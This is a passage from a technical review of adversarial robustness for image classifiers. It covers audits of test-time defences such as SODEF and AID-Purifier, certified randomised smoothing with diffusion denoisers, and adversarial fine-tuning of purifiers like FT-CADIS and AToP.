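| Shi and colleagues | Standard | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% (0.0%) |
| Qian and colleagues | Weak | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% (7.7%) |
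| Chen and colleagues | Standard | 59× | 50% | 5.6% (0.0%) |

No single attack worked best against every defence, so Croce and colleagues used known techniques to build one for each. The details matter most for the defences on robust classifiers, where the original papers had all reported gains.

### SODEF

An image classifier first turns the image into a list of numbers, its features, and a last layer turns the features into a label. SODEF inserts a differential equation between the two:

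dz/dt = f(z)

The features are the starting point z(0), and f is a small trained network. The last layer receives z(T), with T = 5 in the test on a robust classifier. A point where f(z) = 0 is an equilibrium. If every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of f there has a negative real part, the equilibrium is stable and nearby starting points flow towards it. An attack that shifts the features only slightly should therefore leave z(T) almost unchanged.

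To encourage this, Kang and colleagues add penalties during training. One pulls the features towards equilibria. Others push each diagonal entry of the Jacobian to be negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row, which is enough to make an equilibrium stable. The theory covers only small shifts in the features, but a small change to an image can cause a large shift.

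On a TRADES classifier, Kang and colleagues reported that SODEF raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% at an l2 budget of 0.5. In their own l-infinity results for TRADES alone, all three gradient attacks in AutoAttack were stronger than Square Attack, which uses no gradients. With SODEF added, Square Attack was the strongest of the four, leaving 62.21% accuracy compared with 64.15% for the best gradient attack. This is a warning sign that the gradients computed through SODEF were probably poor, since gradients should help an attacker.

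Kang and colleagues also made attacked images against the TRADES classifier and transferred them to SODEF. The flaw in this test was that about 68% of the images reached SODEF unperturbed. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the classifier already mislabels it or if the attack fails. The TRADES classifier labels 85.48% of clean images correctly and 53.69% of attacked ones, so AutoAttack changes only about 32% of the images. Even the successful attacks were weak for transfer, because AutoAttack does not increase the classifier's confidence in the wrong label once it has fooled it.

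Croce and colleagues instead ran APGD, the self-tuning version of PGD in AutoAttack, against the TRADES classifier. They kept the most harmful version of each image, even if it had not fooled that classifier, then tested SODEF on these images.

| Budget | TRADES alone | SODEF, images from AutoAttack | SODEF, images from APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| l2, 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

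With AutoAttack's images, SODEF appears to add at least seven points. With images that all carry a real attack, it does slightly worse than the classifier alone at both budgets. The same happened with the stronger classifier from Rebuffi and colleagues, which Nie and colleagues used behind DiffPure. Kang and colleagues reported a rise from 66.56% to 71.28%, but the audit's combined attacks reduced SODEF to 64.20%.

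The transferred attack needs no gradients through the differential equation. Lee and Kim later attacked SODEF directly and found that its original gradients, like DiffPure's, came from the adjoint method. When they back-propagated directly instead, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.28%, 4.4 points below TRADES alone.

### AID-Purifier

AID-Purifier adds a small discriminator to a trained classifier. The discriminator takes activations from an early and a late layer and estimates the probability that the image has been attacked. Hwang and colleagues train it on clean images, attacked images and blends of the two, so that it responds to weak attacks as well as strong ones. At test time, the purifier essentially runs PGD to lower this probability. For each CIFAR-10 image, it takes ten gradient steps of size 2/255 and keeps the result within 8/255 of the input.

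The original paper reports robust accuracy for all three parts of a matched comparison: 51.64% for an adversarially trained classifier alone, 1.35% for the purifier with a standard classifier, and 52.65% for the purifier with the adversarially trained classifier. Even on these figures, almost all the robustness comes from adversarial training, and the purifier adds about one percentage point.

That point depended on a weak attack. Hwang and colleagues mostly attacked the classifier alone and transferred the images to the defended model. They also tried an attack that combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's, but it was no more effective. This was another warning sign, because an attack designed for a specific defence should be stronger than one that ignores it.

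Croce and colleagues used BPDA to attack the whole system directly. BPDA performs badly against DiffPure but suits a purifier that changes each value by at most 8/255.

| System and attack | CIFAR-10 (8/255) | CIFAR-100 (8/255) | SVHN (12/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 49.3% | 23.3% | 10.5% |
| With purifier, transferred attack | 56.0% | 32.3% | 62.0% |
| With purifier, direct attack | 43.8% | 18.2% | 29.1% |

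On both CIFAR datasets, the direct attack turned an apparent gain into a loss of about five points. One likely reason is that the attacker can exploit the purification steps. The attack and the purifier can each change a pixel value by up to 8/255, so the classifier can receive an image up to 16/255 from the original, twice the distance it was trained to tolerate.

SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, is the exception because the purifier still helped there, although a longer attack reduced the combined accuracy to 25.0%. But the classifier was unusually weak for an adversarially trained model. Croce and colleagues could get more than 40% from standard adversarial training without a purifier.

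### Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense

The anti-adversary layer had the largest reported gain of the five, but a short argument rules that gain out. The layer takes the classifier's predicted label, then applies two gradient steps that increase the classifier's confidence in it. This almost never changes the label, so any image that fools the classifier also fools the defended system, and H equals A against a perfect attack.

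Alfarra and colleagues nevertheless reported that the layer raised the robust accuracy of an AWP classifier from 60.53% to 79.21% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues attribute the rise to obfuscation. They argue that when the classifier is highly confident almost everywhere, its loss becomes so flat that attacks relying on confidence scores run into numerical problems. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, left 66.6% accuracy with or without the layer. APGD images transferred from the classifier reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases, so the audit found a lower accuracy than the 66.6% listed in its table.

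Alfarra and colleagues had conceded in their paper that attacks on the classifier carry over. They argued that this is the least realistic case, since commercial services rarely reveal how their models work, and that the layer is valuable against attackers who can only submit images. That argument is weak, because RayS also only needs to be able to submit images, with up to 10,000 queries per image in this test.

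Hedge Defense does change labels, so it could in principle help. Wu and colleagues had mainly tested it with adversarial images made against the classifier alone. In the audit, the defence appeared to add 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points on three robust classifiers under that kind of attack. Croce and colleagues then added images made against a version of the defence shortened from 20 steps to five, with gradients averaged over four runs. The differences became −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points, with the only loss on the strongest classifier.

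### Standard and robust classifiers

The audit indicates that purification can give a standard classifier some robustness, but it did not make already robust classifiers more robust.

The purifier from Yoon and colleagues is the best evidence that purification helps standard classifiers. It adds noise to ten copies of the image, denoises each in ten steps and averages the classifier's predictions. Its robust accuracy fell from the reported 69.71% to 33.7% when Croce and colleagues took gradients through the whole process and averaged them over 200 runs. Lee and Kim independently measured 33.48%. Both results are far above the 0.0% of the classifier alone, but only about half the robust accuracy of a good adversarially trained network. The purifier also requires 176 times the computation.

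The other purifiers protected standard classifiers much less. The method of Shi and colleagues kept 3.7% accuracy under attack, and DISCO, a purifier outside the audit, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% when Lee and Kim used its full gradients. Adding noise and then removing it seems to protect classifiers in a way that small adjustments to the image do not.

The audit's main gap is that it did not test its most effective purifier with a robust classifier, so the direct evidence for diffusion still comes from later tests of DiffPure and related methods. The audit also did not run the five defences from the robust group on standard classifiers, so it gives no values for H − P.

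Five defences are a small sample, and some of the tests differed from the originals. Croce and colleagues wrote their own version of Hedge Defense because no official code was available. They ran the method of Mao and colleagues on batches of 50 images instead of 512, which may have weakened it. Several tests used 1,000 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a loss of one or two points does not show that a defence does harm.

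The finding of no gain is more secure. Every figure is an upper bound, but attacks on ordinary robust classifiers are mature, while attacks on complicated defences can still improve. Better attacks would therefore probably lower H more than A. Despite these results, Croce and colleagues still consider test-time defences promising.

### Later test-time defences

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) repeated part of the audit on three other robust classifiers, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They counted an image as robust only if it was classified correctly under all nine attacks. SODEF, Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer changed robust accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.50 percentage points.

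Their own defence raised it by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the same classifiers but took twice as much computation to run. It first runs the classifier on a slightly noisy copy of the image to get a provisional label, then runs the classifier again with only the neurons most important to that label switched on. Without the noise, the gain under the nine attacks was exactly zero, because an image that fooled the classifier also produced the wrong provisional label. Six of the attacks target the plain classifier and three target the whole defence. An attack on the noisy first run alone would be a useful further test, since a wrong provisional label would probably make the second run wrong too.

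*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) makes a fixed change to the classifier's last layer, keeping only the directions in feature space that are hardest to attack. The change adds no computation at test time and no randomness, so AutoAttack is a suitable test. The paper reports that robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 59.53% for the classifier alone to 60.72%. However, AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if it survives all four component attacks, and the paper reports 60.21% for one of them, FAB. The two figures cannot both be right for the same images, and if the FAB figure is correct, the gain is at most 0.7 points. In the same comparison, SODEF scored 57.23% and the anti-adversary layer 58.70%, both below the classifier alone.

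*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain. The defence shifts the image by a few pixels in different directions, computes the features of each shifted copy, realigns them and averages them. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, it raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 46.37% to 52.39%, even though the attack used gradients through every shifted copy. The paper also reports 49.78% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.11% for the classifier alone, but gives no AutoAttack result for an attack that accounts for the shifts.

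These three methods show that a test-time addition to a robust classifier can pass its designers' own adaptive tests. None of them removes noise from the image, so they are not evidence that a purifier can pass such tests.

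## Training the classifier on denoised images

If purifiers harm robust classifiers partly because those classifiers never trained on purified images, the obvious fix is to train them on the purifier's output. The best evidence comes from defences with a mathematical guarantee, because their results don't depend on the strength of the attack. In those defences, training on denoised images helps a great deal, and adding an adversarial term to the training gives a few more points of accuracy against large perturbations.

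### Why purified images confuse a classifier

Classifiers usually train on altered copies of their images as well as the originals. The copies may be recoloured, rotated or blended with another picture, which helps the classifier recognise a ship in unusual light or at an odd angle. Developers avoid most of these alterations when they train diffusion models, because the models would then generate unnatural pictures. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) argue that this difference harms any classifier that receives its images from a diffusion purifier. The purifier makes an unusual image more like the purifier's own training data, even if the classifier could have labelled the unpurified image correctly.

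Their argument builds on Nie and colleagues' theorem that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean images closer together. The theorem holds whatever caused the difference, so noise erases a harmless change in colour as well as an attack.

Chen and Lu recoloured ImageNet photographs in the colour styles of 20 other images. They compared three diffusion purifiers with their own purifier, MAEP, an autoencoder that learns to turn attacked images back into the originals. Recolouring lowered accuracy about twice as much with the diffusion purifiers as with MAEP. A ResNet-50 had 80.85% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs without a purifier and 77.97% with MAEP. For DiffPure, they quote 70.01% from earlier work.

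When they purified CIFAR-10 images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100, standard accuracy rose from 89.58% to 94.50%, close to the undefended classifier's 94.78%. A purifier that pulls images towards the wrong training data should have lowered standard accuracy. Robust accuracy fell from 89.45% to 69.00%. Weak purification would produce both changes, so the two tests may have differed in more than the training data.

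The robust accuracies in this study cannot be used to compare defences, because the attacks targeted the classifier without accounting for the purifier. DiffPure scored 87.12% under PGD, about 40 points more than in Lee and Kim's re-test. The standard accuracies do not have this problem, so the evidence for a mismatch comes from them.

Classifiers trained on much more varied images also lose accuracy on denoised images. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) put a diffusion denoiser in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Converting everyday photographs to greyscale lowered the model's accuracy only from 94.89% to 94.36%, but denoising at a high noise level lowered it to 80.60%. The largest version of the model lost just as much. At a very low noise level, the denoiser did not lower accuracy but gave little protection against the stronger attacks.

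Heavy noise destroys detail, so a mismatch between denoised images and the classifier's training data cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy. Retraining the classifier on denoised images can separate the two causes, because it can correct the mismatch but cannot restore lost detail.

### ME-Net and joint training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ME-Net*, trained a classifier on the output of a purifier three years before DiffPure. Their purifier deletes random pixels and then fills them in again. The deletions break up the fine pattern of an attack, and the reconstruction keeps the broad structure of the picture. It treats the image as a matrix X and looks for a simple matrix M that agrees with the remaining pixels:

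minimise ‖M‖\* subject to M_ij ≈ X_ij for every remaining pixel

Here ‖M‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. Keeping it small favours a matrix built from a few simple patterns. This method suits photographs well because fewer than five such patterns capture 90% of the energy in most CIFAR-10 images.

For each training image, Yang and colleagues drew ten random masks and trained the classifier on the ten reconstructions. At test time the system reconstructs the image from one new mask, so the classifier receives the same kind of image it was trained on. The training can be ordinary or adversarial.

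With ordinary training, ME-Net kept 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 64.2% for an adversarially trained network without the reconstruction. But the attacked images came from a separately trained copy of each network, which is a weak test. In the same comparison, thermometer encoding with adversarial training is listed at 77.7%, although Athalye and colleagues had already reduced that combination to 30% with a direct attack.

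Yang and colleagues also attacked ME-Net directly with BPDA and reported that the adversarially trained version beat earlier defences on all four of their datasets. The reliability of this result depends on how well BPDA approximates the reconstruction.

The denoiser and the classifier can also be trained together by repeating three steps. First, an attack on the classifier produces adversarial examples. Next, the denoiser learns to turn these into images that resemble the clean originals and that the classifier labels correctly. Finally, the classifier trains on the clean images, the adversarial examples and the denoised versions of both. AToP, covered in the next section, instead freezes the classifier and trains only the purifier.

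Training the classifier on denoised images should remove the mismatch, since it trains on exactly what the denoiser produces. The testing is again a problem. Joint training can give higher CIFAR-10 accuracy under PGD than with no attack at all, so an attacker would do better to leave the image unchanged. Chen and Lu found the same effect with DISCO, a purifier that learns from attacked images. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 69.78% without an attack and 73.36% under PGD. This is probably because attacks on the classifier alone leave a regular pattern, which the denoiser learns to reverse. An attacker who includes the denoiser in the attack can avoid that pattern, as Lee and Kim did when they broke DISCO.

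Doing the same with a many-step diffusion purifier would take a great deal of computation. If the attack takes seven steps, as in the training by Mądry and colleagues, and the purifier takes 100 denoising steps, each image needs 700 forward and 700 backward runs of the diffusion network for a single update of the classifier. Over 100 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, that makes 3.5 billion runs in each direction, and averaging the gradient over several draws of noise would multiply this total by the number of draws. A purifier with one denoising step needs a hundredth as many runs, and the certified methods below all use a purifier of this kind.

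### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one with a provable guarantee against l2 attacks. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c that maximises P[ f(x + δ) = c ], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the original classifier and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. No attack can change the label unless it moves the image by at least this Euclidean distance:

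R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

The most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "ship" and 10% "truck". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The proof uses the fact that shifting the image by a distance r shifts every noisy copy by r. In the worst case, the boundary between the two classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift. The share of "ship" labels then falls to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), which reaches one half at r = 0.64.

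Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it from samples, usually 100,000 per image on CIFAR-10, and uses a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. The number of samples also limits the radius, which at σ = 0.25 cannot exceed about 0.95 even if all 100,000 samples get the same label. Certifying larger radii requires more noise, which lowers standard accuracy.

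### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Standard classifiers often misclassify noisy images, so randomized smoothing alone certifies very little for them. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun et al., 2020) puts a denoiser in front of the classifier and applies smoothing to the two together. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise, because the smoothing proof already covers any attack within the certified radius.

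Their experiments also showed an early sign of the mismatch. A denoiser trained to preserve the classifier's label gave higher certified accuracy than one trained only to reproduce the pixels.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. They choose the noise level t\* at which the diffusion model expects as much noise as the smoothing adds:

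σ² = (1 − α) / α

The diffusion model's pixel range is twice as wide, so σ doubles. A smoothing noise of 0.25 becomes 0.5, which gives an α of 0.8. DiffPure's usual setting for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a smoothing noise of about 0.17, so even the mildest setting here is noisier.

The diffusion network then estimates the noise once, and the system subtracts it. The result is blurred but mostly faithful to the original. Running the whole reverse process gives a sharper picture but invents details, and standard classifiers label these pictures less accurately. The whole process would also be far too slow to run on 100,000 copies of every image.

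Carlini and colleagues then fine-tuned their classifiers on denoised training images, without any attacks. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the best of three noise levels for each radius. The ViT-B/16 is a larger network and had been trained on more images.

| Classifier behind the denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
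| WideResNet-28-10, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Fine-tuning raised the WideResNet's certified accuracy by six to ten points, and the smaller network caught up with the larger one. The WideResNet labels 95.2% of ordinary test images correctly. Smoothing at σ = 0.5 reduced this to 65.8%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 74.5%. Fine-tuning therefore recovered about 9 of the 29 points lost, which gives a rough measure of the mismatch between denoised and ordinary images. Most of the remaining loss is probably due to lost detail.

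The blur may account for much of the mismatch. When Carlini and colleagues used an 18-step sampler that adds no new noise, the WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images at σ = 0.5 rose from 64.0% to 73.0% without fine-tuning. That sampler runs the diffusion network 35 times per image.

### FT-CADIS

At high noise levels, the denoiser sometimes turns a ship into something that looks like a truck. Plain fine-tuning then teaches the classifier to label that image a ship. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) call such images hallucinated in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*. Their method, FT-CADIS, leaves these images out of the training.

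For each training image x with label y, FT-CADIS makes M noisy copies (four on CIFAR-10), denoises them and classifies the results. The set D contains the denoised images that the classifier still labels correctly. The main loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, CE, over those images only:

L_select = (1/M) · Σ over x̂ in D of CE( f(x̂), y )

If D is empty, the method uses the denoised image with the highest score for the correct class. The adversarial term is:

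L_adv = 1[all M images are in D] · max over i and η of KL( f(x + η), ŷ ), where ‖η − η_i‖₂ ≤ ε

Here η_i is the difference between the i-th denoised image and the original, so x + η_i is the denoised image. A short PGD attack changes it by up to ε, usually 0.25, to maximize the KL divergence between the classifier's output and ŷ, its average output over the M denoised images. The bracket is 1 if the classifier labels all M denoised images correctly and 0 otherwise, so an original with any mislabeled denoised image adds nothing to L_adv. The total loss is L_select + λ · L_adv, where λ weights the adversarial term.

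The attack starts from the denoised image, so its gradients never pass through the diffusion model. This keeps the compute needed for training low. On CIFAR-10 it took about eight hours on four consumer graphics cards. On ImageNet it took 51 hours on four larger cards and updated only about 1% of the classifier's parameters.

| Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
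| Plain fine-tuning (Carlini and colleagues) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| FT-CADIS | 80.3% | 68.4% | 54.5% | 39.9% |

Both rows use the same type of classifier and the same diffusion model, and the gap is widest at the two larger radii. On ImageNet, FT-CADIS certified 71.9% at radius 0.5, 60.1% at 1.0, 45.8% at 1.5, 39.4% at 2.0 and 30.7% at 2.5. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1% and 29.5% at the first four radii with a larger classifier, but they had not fine-tuned it, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new loss.

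An ablation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images isolates the effect of the adversarial term. All rows use σ = 1.0, and accuracy at radius 0 is accuracy without an attack.

| Training loss | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on all denoised images | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| The same, plus the adversarial term | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| FT-CADIS | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
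| FT-CADIS with the adversarial term on every image | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

The adversarial term adds 3.1 points at radius 1.0 and 4.6 at 1.5, but lowers standard accuracy by two points. Leaving out the hallucinated images adds a little more robustness but lowers standard accuracy by another four points. When the adversarial term applied to every image (last row), the classifier came close to guessing among the ten classes, so the results depend heavily on choosing the right images to attack.

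The method's weak point is that it uses the classifier itself to identify images that have lost their class, so it may discard one that kept its class but is hard to classify. Repeating the selection at every training step helps because the classifier improves on denoised images as it trains. When Jang and colleagues kept the initial selection instead, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 fell from 32.4% to 27.3%.

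### Training against the worst noise

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the denoiser's error. Let ε be the noise that the system added and ε̃ the diffusion network's estimate of it. Subtracting the estimate gives:

x̂ = x + √((1 − α)/α) · (ε − ε̃)

With a perfect estimate, the classifier would receive the original image. In practice the estimate has some error, which is multiplied by a factor that grows with the noise level. The paper calls the result a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier's inputs no longer follow the distribution it trained on.

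Plain fine-tuning averages the loss over random noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for the noise that does the most harm:

min over φ of E [ max over ε of −log f_φ(x̂(ε))_y ]

φ is the classifier's weights, and f_φ(x̂)_y is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so the method draws random noise and makes it more harmful with PGD steps. The projection can keep the noise within a set distance of the first draw, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method worked best with no limit. The method took a single PGD step of size 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet.

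This method is very close to ordinary adversarial training through a purifier, although the paper presents it as training against errors in the denoiser. The diffusion network receives only the sum of image and noise, so changing the noise has the same effect as changing the image. At σ = 0.5, a step of 0.1 in the noise is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 13/255. The gradient has to pass through the diffusion network, which is practical only because the denoiser takes one step.

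The tests used a small ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and a much larger BEiT-v2 on ImageNet. The rows for plain fine-tuning and adversarial noise differ only in how the noise is chosen during training.

| Dataset | Training of the classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No fine-tuning | 61.4% | 45.2% | 30.6% | 23.0% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 57.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | – | – |
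| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial noise | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% | – | – |
| ImageNet | No fine-tuning | – | 62% | – | 54% | 40% | 30% |
| ImageNet | Plain fine-tuning | – | 68% | – | 59% | 49% | 39% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial noise | – | 74% | – | 64% | 56% | 40% |

On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. At radius 1.0 it adds 19.8 points, and the adversarial noise adds another 3.8. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of up to five points. The adversarial gains of one to seven points on ImageNet are therefore encouraging but far from certain. At σ = 1.0 and radius 0.5, plain fine-tuning scored two points higher than fine-tuning with adversarial noise.

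The two CIFAR-10 ablations gave similar results. At σ = 1.0, the adversarial noise lowered standard accuracy by 1.6 points and raised certified accuracy by 4.6 points at radius 1.0 and 5.8 points at radius 1.5. The adversarial term in FT-CADIS lowered standard accuracy by 2.0 points and raised certified accuracy by 3.1 and 4.6 points at the same radii. FT-CADIS attacks the denoised image and the other method attacks the noise, so the similar results make it more likely that adversarial training itself caused these changes.

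The final figures are a poor basis for ranking the two methods because the baselines differ by about ten points, more than any adversarial gain in either study. Jang and colleagues certified 50.2% at σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5 using a ResNet-110 without fine-tuning, while Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 39.8% with what should be nearly the same system. The average certified radii in the 2025 paper are also unsuitable for ranking the methods, because they are too large for its own accuracies and seem to leave out misclassified images.

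### Comparison with smoothing without a denoiser

Both ablations measure H − P, which is what adversarial training adds to a purifier. The natural comparison for H − A is SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that adversarially trains a smoothed classifier without a denoiser. Its strongest published version had a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 74.9% at radius 0.25, 63.4% at 0.5, 51.9% at 0.75 and 39.6% at 1.0.

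Against these figures, FT-CADIS gains about five points at the two smaller radii and matches them at 1.0. The covariate-shift method loses five points at radius 0.25 and gains seven at 1.0. Neither comparison is well matched, because FT-CADIS used a large classifier with extra pre-training, SmoothAdv used additional training images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues tested on only 500 images. At radius 1.5, FT-CADIS certified 23.5%, compared with 30.4% for the best smoothing methods without a denoiser.

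Even so, the denoiser does much better here than DiffPure did in front of a robust classifier. One reason is that smoothing adds noise with or without a denoiser, so denoising makes the classifier's task easier. In the earlier l-infinity tests, the robust classifier on its own received images without added noise, and the purifier made its task harder.

### Certificates and attacks

A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, apart from a 0.1% chance of sampling error per image, whereas a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would fail. Weak gradients therefore cannot explain the gains from the adversarial terms, although they could explain the gain that Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure.

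The guarantee applies to a majority vote over many noisy copies, not to the single purification run that most DiffPure tests use. Certification is also slow, taking Jang and colleagues about nine minutes per CIFAR-10 image on seven graphics cards. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robustness, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Comparing a certified 68.4% at an l2 budget of 0.5 with a robust classifier's measured 82.32% at the same budget therefore does not show which system is more robust.

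The comparison is even less meaningful between different budgets. An l-infinity attack at 8/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so its l2 length can be up to (8/255) × √3072 = 1.74. An l2 certificate covers every such attack only if its radius is at least that large, and FT-CADIS certifies less than 25% of images even at radius 1.5. At 2/255 the maximum length is only 0.43, where FT-CADIS certifies 71.8%. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, an l-infinity attack at 4/255 can reach a length of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in any of these ImageNet tests.

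## Adversarial fine-tuning of GAN and autoencoder purifiers

A hybrid can freeze the classifier and train the purifier against attacks, instead of training the classifier to cope with purified images. The simplest example is *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, in which Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) took two purifiers that fill in missing parts of an image and fine-tuned them so that a standard classifier would label the repaired images correctly. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack by 13 to 14 points. Later tests of similar purifiers under stronger attacks still showed gains of roughly 5 to 12 points, depending on the purifier and the dataset.

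### How AToP works

The system damages the image at random, repairs it and then classifies it:

label = f( g( t(x) ) )

Here t is the random damage, g the purifier and f the classifier. Lin and colleagues tried three kinds of damage:

- **Masking** deletes a quarter of the image in square patches. On CIFAR-10 the patches are 4 × 4 pixels, so 16 of the 64 patches disappear.
- **Noise and masking** adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 before deleting the patches. The noise is four to eight times as large as an attack at 8/255, depending on the scale of the pixel values.
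- **Full replacement** repeats the noise and masking with four masks that together cover the whole image. It keeps only the filled-in patches, so the purifier generates every pixel.

One purifier is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator fills in the missing patches, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the results from real photographs. The other purifier is an autoencoder trained to restore noisy, partly masked images. Both repair an image in a single pass.

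Fine-tuning starts from the finished purifier and adds the classifier's error to the loss. For the GAN, the loss averaged over the training images is:

L = D(x′) − D(g(t(x′))) + ‖x′ − g(t(x′))‖₁ + 0.1 · CE( f(g(t(x′))), y )

D is the discriminator's realism score, CE is the cross-entropy, y is the correct label and x′ is an attacked image. The attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large gradient step. The first three terms are the GAN's original loss, and the last one is new. Training updates only the purifier's weights.

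The third term compares the purifier's output with the attacked image x′, not with the clean original, so the original loss does not reward the purifier for removing the attack. Only the classification term does, and only where the leftover attack makes the classifier less accurate. Lin and colleagues accept that the purifier may reproduce part of the attack as long as the label stays correct. They also observe that the fine-tuned purifier adds its own information to the image, which helps the classifier. AToP is thus close to ordinary adversarial training of one large network whose last part, the classifier, is frozen.

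### Results under AutoAttack

The table gives robust accuracy before and after fine-tuning, with a standard WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier.

| Purifier | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 59.57% → 72.85% | 63.69% → 80.47% | 38.89% → 43.55% |
| Autoencoder | 44.73% → 59.18% | 45.12% → 65.43% | 38.48% → 40.23% |

The CIFAR-10 gains are far too large to be due to chance, even with only 512 test images. The CIFAR-100 gains are much smaller, and the autoencoder's 1.75-point gain could easily be due to chance.

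On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the fine-tuned GAN also beat a robust classifier of the same architecture, which scored 65.24% without extra training data. On these figures, the hybrid is better than both of its parts, with H − P at 13.3 points and H − A at 7.6 points. The hybrid's standard accuracy was 90.62%, about three points above the robust classifier's.

AToP protected against several types of attack after fine-tuning on only one, whereas adversarial training typically gives narrower protection. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, it kept 71.2% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, 73.4% under l2 attacks of length 1 and 56.4% under spatial attacks, all well above the figures for a classifier trained on l-infinity attacks. DiffPure's results were within three points of AToP's, so most of this breadth probably comes from damaging and rebuilding the image. Testing the GAN before fine-tuning would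 have settled the question, but the comparison leaves it out.

All of these figures depend on AutoAttack, which is unreliable against randomised purifiers, although Lin and colleagues averaged its gradients over several runs to allow for the randomness. They also tested PGD+EOT with an l2 budget of 1.0 and 20 attack steps. In that test, with noise and masking, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 63.09% to 68.75%. This gain of 5.7 points is smaller than the 16.8 points for the GAN under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. The stronger attack may explain only part of the difference, because the budgets also differ.

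AToP lacks a PGD+EOT result at the usual l-infinity budget. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) includes AToP's AutoAttack results in a comparison table but gives no PGD result for it. In the same table, a diffusion purifier's accuracy is 79.10% under AutoAttack but only 48.83% under PGD. AToP's single-pass purifiers are easier to attack properly than a diffusion model, so AutoAttack may have overstated their robustness by less. Even so, a drop of eight points would put the GAN purifier behind the robust classifier.

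### Noise and fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues tested each kind of damage with and without fine-tuning, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They attacked with BPDA, which they note amounts to attacking the classifier alone.

| Damage | Fine-tuned | Standard accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
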